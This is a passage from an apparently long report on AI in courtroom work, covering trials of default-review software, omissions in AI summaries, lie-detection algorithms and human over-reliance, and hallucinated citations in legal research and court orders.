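| | Students alone | Students with machine |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 29 | 31 |
| Defects missed | 3 | 1 |
| Sound files wrongly rejected | 42 | 23 |
| Sound files accepted | 130 | 149 |

With the software, accuracy rose from 159 out of 204 to 180. Recall was already 91% and rose to 97%, a difference of two reviews. Most of the improvement was in precision. Unaided, the students rejected 71 files on this ground and were right about 29 (41%). With the software, they rejected 54 and were right about 31 (57%).

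The other requirements follow much the same pattern. Of the 76 errors the software prevented, 68 were wrong rejections and eight were missed defects. The students mostly erred by rejecting too much, whereas the court had granted all 92 requests in the audit. Most of the measured gain therefore corrects a mistake that the court's attorneys seldom seem to make. Worledge and colleagues point out that the students' readiness to reject may also have hidden a benefit of the software, because reviewers who approve nearly everything miss many more defects that it could help them catch.

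Only 89 of the 1,428 answers concerned a real defect, so approving everything without reading it would have scored 93.8%, slightly more than the aided students' 93.6%. But the aided students caught 75 of the 89 defects, compared with 67 for the unaided students.

Aided students more often noticed when the company had asked for more than its complaint allowed, which may be the most valuable change for the cardholder. They noticed in 17 of 18 reviews, and the unaided students in 11. But the aided students also made five more wrong rejections, so their accuracy was hardly any higher (last row of the accuracy table). Worledge and colleagues attribute the change in recall to only one or two cases, so it could easily disappear in a larger trial. When the ownership record had a defect that should block the judgment, both groups missed it three times out of six.

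### The machine errors that people caught

The over-reliance analysis compares the two groups on the items that the machine got wrong. The aided students corrected most of these errors but still did slightly worse than the students who saw no recommendations, so the wrong recommendations probably misled some of them. The aided students did worse across the requirements, though few cases were involved on each.

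The effect was larger on items that the machine got right. Aided students mostly accepted the correct answer where unaided students had gone wrong, and these gains more than made up for the losses.

Each answer was either yes or no, so students who rejected a wrong recommendation automatically gave the right answer, and the "medium" judgments that complicated the guilt experiments could not occur. The yes-or-no format also makes it possible to estimate how often students rejected correct recommendations. If they corrected more than half of the software's 106 errors, at most 52 of their own 91 errors came from following it. In at least 39 cases, therefore, a student rejected a correct recommendation, or about 3% of the software's correct answers. A court that trained its staff only to be more suspicious of the software might well increase that number.

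### From the classroom to the court

The trial tested students who were new to the work. Court staff may have handled hundreds of these files and had feedback from judges, which could make them quicker to spot a bad recommendation, but they could equally have become used to approving everything. The students also had ten minutes per file and a checklist, which the court does not routinely use. The researchers suggest that unaided reviewers with less time would miss more defects, so the software might help more in court than it did in the trial. But an attorney in a hurry also has less time to open the quoted page, and the trial did not test anyone working at the court's pace.

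The website marked any requirement that a student had not reached as "Satisfied". Since about 94% of the requirements were in fact satisfied, a blank answer was more likely to be right than an unaided student's answer. If the slower, unaided group left more blanks, this rule raised that group's accuracy and made the software's accuracy advantage look smaller. It would also have exaggerated the software's benefit for recall, because a blank counted as a missed defect whenever the requirement was not satisfied.

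Every file in the trial met the requirements for a sworn declaration and an agreement to the debt, so the trial cannot show whether anyone, with or without the software, would notice if one of those documents were missing. The trial offers some reassurance about bias. The researchers replaced the defendants' names in 155 files with names associated with different races and genders, and the software's average accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between groups. The test did not vary addresses or spending patterns, which could still reveal a defendant's background.

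The students used the software for a single session, so nobody knows whether staff would still check the quotes after six months. A persistent error could have large consequences. In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026), a California judge, considers default review a good candidate for a first check by software because so much of it is structured. But Schwartz also warns that a court-wide tool repeats a mistake more consistently than a single judge would. If the software misreads one debt buyer's standard declaration, it may misread it in every case the company files.

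Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the Los Angeles court, and Stanford University (2026) has announced real-world trials of AI error checks in eviction cases there. The court is also testing an AI clerk from the company Learned Hand under a contract worth about $314,000. According to Piedmont Exedra's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, the company says it tests for accuracy and bias but has not published the results.

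### Highlights, quotes and summaries

Software can also help a reader without recommending an answer. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students three legal complaints and asked them questions about each while it was still on the screen. A quarter of the students had no help, and the others had a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, or both. The highlighting shaded words in darker blue the more they had influenced the model's summary.

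Students without help took just over 22 minutes on average, while those with highlighting alone took just under 16, or 29.7% less. Summaries alone saved no time. Students with both highlighting and summaries were slower than those with only highlighting, although the evidence for that difference is weak. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

The summaries unsurprisingly failed to help, because the questions asked for details that a single sentence about the dispute cannot provide, such as the state in which a company had its address for service. It is less clear why the highlighting worked. Students with highlighting were no more accurate on questions whose answers happened to be highlighted, and Nielsen and colleagues could not establish how the highlighting saved time.

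The experiment also provides no evidence about machine errors, because the researchers used only the summaries that two attorneys had both judged fit to publish, 58 out of 100. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, under an agreement that guaranteed their academic freedom. The experiment does show that a good summary can be of no use to someone who needs particular facts from a document.

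A summary is also harder to check than a quotation. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, timed 31 paid annotators as they checked AI answers to general and medical questions against the cited sources. Rewording the quotations added more than 40% to the checking time, and some of the freer answers took up to three times as long to check as quotations. The reader of a quotation only has to make sure it isn't taken out of context, but for a paraphrase she also has to decide whether the new words mean the same thing. Freer answers also often combine several sources, which gives her more passages to compare.

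The paper states the difference formally. Let *Q* be the cited quotes and *u* the sentence that the machine writes. A faithful paraphrase has the same content as its sources, while a summary only has to follow from them:

paraphrase: *Q* ⇔ *u*

summary: *Q* ⇒ *u*

Checking only that an answer follows from the source allows the machine to leave things out. For example, a declaration might record that the cardholder paid $50 on 4 December 2022 and disputed the rest of the balance. The sentence "She last paid on 4 December 2022" follows from the declaration and passes the check, but it omits the dispute. Readers may not object to such omissions. The annotators rated the freer answers, which take the longest to verify, as much more useful than lists of source passages.

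### What summaries of court files leave out

Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *Gavel*, measured such omissions in real court records. They had 12 language models summarise 100 cases, most filed in 2025, and compared the results with summaries by legal experts, who spend one to four hours on each. They used a 26-item checklist, which included the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3% of the checklist information in the experts' summaries, and 66.6% of the checklist information in its own summaries matched theirs. For ten of the 12 models, the second figure was at least ten percentage points higher than the first, and Dou and colleagues conclude that the models omit information more often than they invent it.

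A true detail that the expert had chosen to omit also counted as a mismatch, so the score doesn't mean that a third of what the best model wrote was false. Some of the models' omissions may reflect length, since on the longest cases the leading models mostly wrote 500 to 800 words where the experts wrote about 1,200. Another language model did the scoring, and it extracted checklist items imperfectly. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

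The omissions varied by item. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three settlement items. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so those scores are rough. Still, a settlement can change what a court has left to decide, and a reader who sees the correct filing date and parties has no particular reason to suspect that a settlement is missing. Settlements usually appear only once, near the end of a file, while the parties' names recur throughout.

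Longer files also made the summaries worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's checklist score was about 10% lower on the longest cases, at around 512,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), than on the shortest, at around 32,000. A 55-page debt file would probably be close to the shortest cases in length. Models that read each case in sections and updated a running checklist recovered 28.2 percentage points more of the experts' information than the leading models' summaries did. But a wrong entry tended to stay on the checklist through all the later sections.

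A federal judge in Texas ran a less formal comparison on one of his own cases, a challenge to a state election law with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) prints an intern's summary of how curbside voting works next to one by a commercial AI tool, both with references to the record. The tool took seconds, drew on several witnesses and linked its statements to the testimony. But it omitted the intern's points that the process can take more than 45 minutes and that the new law requires a private helper to sign an oath. Both could matter in a lawsuit about the law's burdens. The comparison is not quite fair, since the intern had only one witness's testimony from one day to summarise. Still, checking the tool's links would not reveal these omissions, even if every link were accurate.

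The judge's prompt also affects what the software leaves out. Rodriguez had already published his decision when he asked the tool for findings of fact, and only two or three of the 12 pages it produced were relevant. He then got specific, accurate examples with a much more detailed prompt, which asked for conclusions showing how the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech but not for testimony to the contrary. A judge who used that prompt before deciding would have received properly cited evidence for only one side.

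A second model can check a summary for gaps, but it has the same difficulty noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes by researchers who sell evaluation software, found that rewording the instructions or having the models vote did not make omissions reliably detectable. Giving the checking model a list of facts and asking about each one separately did help. The Default Assistant's checklist works in a similar way, which is probably a good reason to prefer it to a general summary of the debt file. But even a long checklist has gaps. In the court records Dou and colleagues studied, 78% of the experts' summaries included facts that fitted none of the 26 items.

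## Judging witnesses and weighing evidence

If the cardholder comes to court and says that she never opened the account, the seven-item checklist is no longer enough to decide the case. The company might produce statements posted to her old address and a record of one payment. She might reply that a former partner opened the account in her name and made the payment himself. Even if every document is genuine and every quotation accurate, the judge still has to decide whether to believe her.

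The British judges gave this as their reason for wanting humans to keep doing first-instance fact-finding. In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter on the same focus groups, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen quote one judge who would not let AI set out the facts because "it may depend on who's telling the truth".

It is also hard to check whether the judge was right, because nobody may ever learn who opened the cardholder's account. By contrast, the researchers who tested software on the debt files could write an answer key because the answers were in the files.

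Appeals do little to fill this gap. Under Rule 52 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an appeal court can set aside a judge's finding of fact only if it is clearly erroneous, and must give due regard to the trial judge's opportunity to judge the witnesses' credibility. The trial judge heard the witnesses speak, while the appeal judges usually have only a transcript. Mistaken findings about witnesses will therefore often survive an appeal, so a low reversal rate is weak evidence that a court believes the right people. If a trial judge took her view of a witness from software that had read the transcript, there would be much less reason to defer to her, since the appeal judges could run the same software on the same text.

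### A lie detector and the people who used it

Because researchers lack statements already known to be true or false, they ask people to lie. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had participants describe a real plan for the weekend and then an invented one. Participants earned £2 if a later reader believed the lie. The researchers used 1,536 of these statements to train and test a classifier built on BERT, an open-source language model from Google. It correctly classified 66.9% of the statements not used in training.

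Another 2,040 people then each read one statement and decided whether it was true. They knew that half of the statements were lies. A correct answer earned them £0.50, and an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, and another saw the algorithm's prediction automatically. People in the other two groups could request the prediction for £0.05, but in one of those groups nobody who asked received it.

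Without the algorithm, people were right 46.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They accused only 19% of writers. The published rates give these counts for each group:

| Group | Justified accusations | False accusations | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Could request the prediction, never received it | 55 | 63 | 48.4% |
| Could request the prediction and received it | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
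| Everyone saw the prediction | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
| Algorithm alone | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

About a third of the people who could ask for the prediction did so. Among those who asked and were shown the word "lie", 85% made the accusation, compared with 40% of people who saw the same prediction without asking. People who asked but didn't receive a prediction accused 28% of writers, and those who never asked accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the people who wanted the algorithm were probably not much more suspicious to begin with, but they were far more willing to accuse someone once it predicted a lie. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that an algorithm lets people shift some of the responsibility for an accusation. They also found that people asked for the prediction more often when they thought the algorithm was better than they were at detecting lies.

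The algorithm is less impressive than its overall accuracy implies. It caught 81% of the lies but also labelled 47% of the true statements as lies. Its accusations were right 63% of the time only because half of the statements were lies. With *b* for the share of statements that are lies,

share of accusations that are right = 0.81*b* / (0.81*b* + 0.47(1 − *b*))

If one witness in ten lied, about 16% of the witnesses whom the software flagged as lying would be lying, and the other five out of six would be telling the truth. A court could not do this calculation reliably, because it does not know how many of its witnesses lie.

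### Why people could not correct it

The law students who reviewed debt files with software corrected more than half of its errors and rejected only about 3% of its correct answers. Readers of the weekend plans did much worse. The published rates imply that when the prediction appeared automatically, they rejected 83 of the algorithm's 169 wrong predictions (49%) and 136 of its 341 correct ones (40%). Because they were only slightly more likely to reject a wrong prediction than a correct one, their review raised the error rate from 33% to 44%.

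The students could open the page that the software quoted, but someone who reads that a stranger plans to go hiking on Saturday has no source to check. She has to accept or reject the software's prediction about whether the statement is true using the same weak impression she would have relied on without it. Earlier work by Kleinberg and Verschuere found a similar result. Their software was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its predictions.

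A much more accurate lie detector does not remove the problem. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people short accounts of an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work, some of them partly invented. A fictitious AI system rated each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own ratings on the same scale. The system was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the rest.

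The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. Random guessing would score 0.5. The accurate system scored 0.90 alone, but the people who used it scored 0.76. People who used the poor system scored 0.57 and the system alone scored 0.54, a difference that was not significant.

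Participants moved furthest from the AI when it was most confident that someone was lying, which the researchers connect with people's reluctance to call someone a liar. Part of the pattern may come from the scale itself, because a person who ignored the AI and always answered near the middle would also end up furthest from its most confident ratings. The scale does not explain the drop from 0.90 to 0.76. That drop means a court could lose much of the benefit of an excellent lie detector by having a person review its output. A reviewer who always followed the software would preserve its accuracy, but the software would then be finding the facts in the reviewer's place.

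### Whether newer models do better

So far, larger language models do not seem to have made lie detection much more accurate. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research and pooled the results of 3,653 classifiers. Average accuracy was 74.4% where lies and truths were equally common. Trained people who score statements by hand reach about 70%, so the reviewers suspect a ceiling between 70% and 75%. After adjusting for differences between datasets, they found that large language models did slightly worse than older statistical methods such as logistic regression.

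When nine in ten statements belonged to one class, the classifiers averaged 83.6% accuracy, below the 90% they would have reached by always choosing that class. Classifiers also did worse on a new dataset than on the one their training examples came from, and a court would always be using them on new material.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four language models on 700 statements, half of them lies. The statements were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, students' denials that they had cheated in a trivia game, and testimony from public trials. The researchers told the models to apply one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs also gave them passages from the research behind it. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, and the extra passages made no difference.

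The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but a very large effect on how often the models judged statements true. Under the "verifiability approach", which holds that honest people offer details that others could check, the models judged 32% of statements true. Under truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other, they judged 88% true. Levine devised truth-default theory but took no part in building the tools or calculating the results. If a court bought such a tool, the number of witnesses it disbelieves might therefore depend on a paragraph of instructions that the parties never see.

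Markowitz and Levine cite earlier work in which GPT-4o scored nearly 80% on trial testimony, which seems to be the most relevant test. But testimony rarely comes with an independent record of the truth. The 2026 review by Loconte and colleagues describes datasets of hearing transcripts in which the researchers inferred who had lied from the judge's decision. An innocent defendant whom the court disbelieved is therefore labelled a liar. A high score on such a dataset shows that the software agrees with courts' decisions, but is no evidence that it would correct their mistakes. Only 12% of the reports in the review used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

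### Sorting evidence and weighing it

Most disputes about facts also involve documents, and language models handle part of that work better. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of 1,414 yes-or-no test items based on Korean court decisions, includes a task on linking evidence to claims, such as recognising what a party means to prove with a receipt. A single annotator drafted the items and three Korean attorneys checked them. The 13 models tested did fairly well on this task. But the task does not require them to decide which of two conflicting documents to believe, so a good score does not show that a model can weigh evidence.

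The models again had the most trouble with omissions. Across all the tasks, the strongest model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.93 out of 1 on items that tested for invented content but 0.53 on those that tested for omissions. Guessing would earn about 0.5 if true and false statements were equally common. Omissions matter a great deal when weighing evidence, because one overlooked letter can change which account is more plausible.

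The models also tended to change their answers when the prompt favoured a particular conclusion. A judge who asks whether the payment record undermines the cardholder's story has hinted at an answer, and may then mistake the model's agreement for an independent opinion. One of the British judges in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* hoped that software would be free of confirmation bias, since "The AI doesn't know what you think the answer is," but a question like this can reveal it.

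### Should a court see a credibility score?

The argument for giving judges a score starts from how badly people detect lies. In one comparison on interview transcripts, summarised by Loconte and colleagues (2025), lay people were right 54.7% of the time, experts 59.4% and the best algorithm 77.3%. Judges may also respond to factors unrelated to the case. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen mention the weather, sporting events and the time of day as influences on how much attention judges pay to legally relevant details. Software that reads only a transcript would at least not be affected by these.

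But these experiments remove most of what a judge uses. Markowitz and Levine name evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect a lie, and their task allowed neither. The judge in the cardholder's case can ask where the cardholder was living when someone opened the account, compare signatures and hear the former partner. Chance-level performance on a short text from a stranger is weak evidence of how well the judge would do with those. A lie detector would also not catch honest mistakes. If the cardholder has forgotten a card she opened nine years ago, she is not lying when she denies opening it.

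Errors could also fall unevenly on different groups of witnesses. About 82% of the reports in the 2026 review used English-language data, so there is much less evidence about people who testify in other languages or through an interpreter. In *TriBench-Ko*, some models changed their answers when only a legally irrelevant detail changed, such as a person's gender. That test concerned court documents rather than credibility, but it gives some reason to expect a similar problem in credibility scores, which overall accuracy would not reveal.

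A score is also very hard for a party to challenge. If the judge disbelieves the cardholder because she said she moved in 2019 and her lease began in 2021, she can produce an earlier lease, but a software rating that her testimony is 72% likely to be deceptive gives her no specific point to rebut. Asking the software for reasons is of limited help, because the models that Markowitz and Levine tested gave a written reason for nearly every judgment and were still wrong almost half the time.

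Lay fact-finders may not be especially cautious about a machine's opinion. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, gave about 3,500 Japanese participants descriptions of murder cases in which a judge and an AI system recommended opposite sentences. Participants showed no preference for the judge's view over the AI's. This result could mean that they gave both equal weight or that they ignored both, and choosing a sentence is a different task from deciding whom to believe. Still, it would be unwise to assume jurors would discount a credibility score merely because it came from software.

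The evidence is fairly strong that current lie detectors are not good enough for judging witnesses. Even with a better one, a judge could not check the output or explain it to the person it concerned.

### Work that leaves the finding to the judge

Software can still help with disputed facts, for example by preparing a chronology, if everything it produces points to a source the judge can read for herself. One British judge said that a judicial assistant might prepare a chronology, but that the judge would "go to the individual documents" when writing the judgment. Judges could use a chronology from software in the same way if every entry had a page reference, much like the quotations in the debt-file tool.

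The wording of an entry can present a disputed fact as settled. "4 December 2022: cardholder pays $50" states as fact a payment that she denies making, whereas "4 December 2022: the company's records show a $50 payment from the cardholder; she denies making it (pages 12 and 40)" leaves the point open. Someone who reads the shorter version at the start of the case may never notice that the payment was disputed.

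A list of contradictions between statements can work in the same way. The software puts two passages side by side, and the judge decides whether they really conflict and whether the conflict matters. A false alarm takes up a minute of her time. She should not treat the number of contradictions as a measure of dishonesty, because honest people misremember dates and a rehearsed lie can be consistent. The software should also search both sides' evidence with the same instructions. A list that covered only the cardholder's statements would make the cardholder look unreliable even if the company's witness had contradicted himself more often.

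The verifiability approach may be more useful for finding leads than for predicting whether a witness is lying. Software could list the details in the cardholder's account that someone could check, such as the address where she says she was living or the name of the former partner. The parties could then look for the lease or call the partner as a witness. This would give the judge more evidence, which each side could dispute.

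All of these lists can omit something. One of the British judges worried that people who rely on AI to learn what the documents contain will stop browsing them and so miss the item that "doesn't fit". A judge could reduce that risk by reading the main statements before opening the list, and by asking each party what the list leaves out. If the cardholder has come to court, she may well spot a gap first, because she knows her own story.

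## Legal research

Suppose the cardholder objects to the sworn declaration in her file, in which an employee of the debt buyer who never worked at the bank describes the bank's records. To find out whether the hearsay rules allow this, the judge has to look beyond the file to a statute and earlier decisions. Research errors should be easier to catch than mistakes about witnesses, because anyone with access to the same decisions can look up the answer.

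### From question to citation

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, the method behind the Default Assistant, but they search a database of law instead of a single case file. The judge's question has to specify California law and the present date, or the tool may answer from another state's decisions. When the tool searches for relevant passages, it may miss a decision that describes the same problem in different words, and it will miss any decision that isn't in the database.

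Ranking matters because the model reads only the top results. If it reads ten passages and the controlling case (the one the court has to follow) ranks fifteenth, the tool has in effect left it out. A ranking based on similar wording also doesn't account for whether a case comes from a supreme court or a trial court, or whether a later decision has overruled it, unless the designers build that in.

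The model then writes an answer, which may go beyond what the passages support. Finally, it adds citations, with case names, volume and page numbers, and perhaps quotations. If it fills a gap from memory, it can get any of these wrong or invent them.

*Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a test of whole research systems, traced most of their hallucinations to earlier failures of retrieval. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, examined what models do when the right authority is missing. The test uses 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case for its holding, the point of law the case decided, but the holding is blank and the model has to pick it from a list. Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 items, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

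On those 1,670 items, six text-generating models still picked a holding between 38% and 86% of the time. The best of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had picked the right holding 88% of the time when it was always on the list. Demir ran the models at low reasoning settings, so they might do better with more computation. But Demir cites research in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

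Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the altered items. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items that had a right answer, compared with less than 8% for the text-generating models. Compared with Gemini, Jev picked about 130 fewer wrong holdings in the altered items, but wrongly chose "none of these" at least 660 more times in the items that had a right answer. That is about five extra look-ups for each wrong citation avoided, which seems worthwhile if the citation would otherwise go into a court order.

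### Which errors are easiest to find

A judge can catch an invented case or quotation with a search, but she has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the claim it is cited for. A missing controlling case is the hardest error to detect, because she has to know the law already or repeat the research.

Reading cited cases takes much longer than confirming that they exist. At half a minute each, a law clerk could confirm in under eight minutes that 15 cited cases exist, but reading the 15 opinions at 20 minutes each would take five hours.

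Software can do some of this checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and added AI-written statements of what real cases had decided. They then asked language models with search tools to find the errors. The table ranks the errors by how easily a judge could detect them and shows the share that OpenAI's GPT-5 found.

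| Error | What the judge has to do | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation | More than 80% |
| Invented quotation | Open the case and search for the words | 95% |
| Real case that does not support the claim | Read and interpret the opinion | 83% |
| Controlling case left out | Repeat the research | Not tested |

GPT-5 was much worse at spotting wrong page references. It found only 53% of them, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Its success with quotations is impressive because the planted errors changed only a word or two.

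Only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, so a clerk would have to check about three false alarms for every two real errors. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own agent software, was correct in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors. Half of the excerpts from legal briefs contained a planted error, and a larger share of flags would be false in filings with fewer errors.

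Even an invented case is hard to identify without a complete database. The test included 132 genuine citations for which CourtListener, a free collection of US opinions, returned no result. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) keeps the models' answers fixed and changes only the database used to check them. It concludes that the database's coverage determines the hallucination rate that researchers report.

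### How often the tools get the law wrong

In 2023, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of commercial AI research tools, one from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That was less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison, but still far too often for a judge to rely on an answer without checking it. The products have had two years to change, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

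Newer models have not steadily become more reliable on citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

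A low rate per citation can still spoil a large share of documents. With *h* for the share of citations that are false and *n* for the number of citations in a document,

chance of at least one false citation = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

For a document with ten citations, this comes to 12% at the GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate. The formula assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, fewer documents are affected, but each has more errors. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous, so a judge is less likely to recognise them.

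Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number, so they left out real cases cited for the wrong point, which are common in court filings. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support. The true share is probably higher, since these errors are harder to notice than invented cases.

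Models can check such claims fairly well when given the right opinion. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested models on 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter of the claims were accurate, half contradicted the decision, and a quarter were neither supported nor contradicted by it. One kind of distortion changed "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". With the full text of the decision, the strongest models were up to 97% accurate. They were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction, and did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible precedent the decision had never cited.

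*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, found that standard retrieval measures marked systems down for finding relevant cases other than the expected ones, and it argues that experts need to assess the results. It also found that hallucination and misapplication of the law accounted for only 40% of the claims that the cited documents did not support, so a court that eliminated those errors would still have the other 60%.

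### Research tools compared with lawyers

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares research tools with people. Six law firms helped to write 200 questions on US law, with reference answers and sources. Lawyers from another firm had two weeks to answer them using any resources except generative AI. The AI products were ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. With *A* for accuracy, *S* for the quality of the sources and *P* for presentation,

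score = 0.5*A* + 0.4*S* + 0.1*P*

The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80%. The lawyers scored 71% on accuracy, according to a press release about Alexi on Business Wire. The specialist tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources. Most participants scored about 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

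The weighted score behind these good results for the AI products is a poor guide to whether a judge could use an answer, because an answer that gets the law wrong can still earn 50% for excellent sources and presentation. Vals AI acknowledges that the lawyers may also have lost points for short answers that omitted some expected elements. Every question specified the jurisdiction to search, which removed one possible source of error for the tools.

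One set of figures in the report is inconsistent. Vals AI says that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those figures imply that the AI products led by at least 21 points overall, but they led by only 5 to 9. The margins may refer to different comparisons, but until Vals AI explains them, the overall scores are safer to use.

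The choice of products also limits the comparison. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are missing, so the results cannot show whether the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products have improved since 2024.

### People working with the tools

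The benchmark tested lawyers and software separately, whereas in a court people would use the software. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of two AI tools on six legal tasks, including analysing a complaint and drafting a persuasive letter. The tools were o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. An online catalogue entry, Empirical Economics of AI's *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, gives the sample as 127 law students, though the site warns that its content may contain errors.

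The tools significantly raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. If productivity means work of a given quality per hour, students would have needed 43% to 67% of their usual time. The quality of the analysis improved with o1-preview. Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to the students' work, but Schwarcz and colleagues do not claim this of o1-preview. They suggest, but did not test, that combining retrieval with a reasoning model would do better than either alone.

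The gains are large, and they come from people using the tools rather than from the tools alone. But a student writing a persuasive letter looks for authority that helps one side, while a judge also needs the cases that hurt it. The hallucination result also does not measure how many controlling cases the students missed. The trial in Pakistan's courts, where judges asked an AI assistant their own research questions, is closer to judicial work.

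AI may also be less useful to people who are already good at the task. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a discussion of later research, Schwarcz describes stronger writers who sometimes did worse after using AI to revise their work. Fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI may explain this.

### How false cases reached court orders

A judge who never uses AI can still sign an order that cites an invented case, because trial courts often ask one of the lawyers to draft the order. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Georgia Court of Appeals, 2025), a woman had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before publishing notice of the case instead of having her served in person. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

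The husband's lawyer had cited both cases in an earlier filing and appears to have prepared the order. When the wife's side pointed out the false cases on appeal, the husband's lawyer did not respond to the point and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases was cited to support a request for legal fees. The appeal court vacated the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum. It made no finding about who or what had put the false cases into the order.

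In *Campos v. Munoz* (2026), a man wanted shared custody of Kyra, the dog his former partner had kept. The former partner's lawyer, who was also her cousin, cited an invented case, *Marriage of Twigg*, which came from a blogger's article on Reddit. The volume and page number belong to a real criminal case, so anyone who looked them up would have seen the problem. The California Court of Appeal's opinion is in the State Bar of California's *Panel 2 Written Materials*.

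In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026) uses the title term for the way a false case gains credibility as it passes through real legal documents. In one dispute between a man and a woman, the man lost, and the court told his lawyer to write up the ruling. The lawyer's draft cited a false case, *Twigg*, and included a second false citation, and the court approved it. The man's side noticed only during the appeal. The woman's lawyer then insisted that *Twigg* was genuine and supplied further invented details, which the lawyer later conceded might have come from AI. She explained that she had seen the case in the court's record and assumed "the citations had already been vetted".

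The California appeal court held that the trial court had abused its discretion by relying on invented cases, but it left the order in place. The man had forfeited the complaint because his own lawyer had drafted the order and raised no objection. The court fined the woman's lawyer $5,000. Both trial courts had made much the same error, but the wife in Georgia got a new hearing and the man in California did not, largely because of whose lawyer had drafted each order.

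### Opponents, clerks and appeal courts

Opposing lawyers may not check citations, even though they have a strong reason to. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for briefs full of fabricated quotations and citations. According to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion*, opposing counsel seemed unaware of the fabrications until the court raised the issue. Partly for this reason, the court refused to award that side its legal fees.

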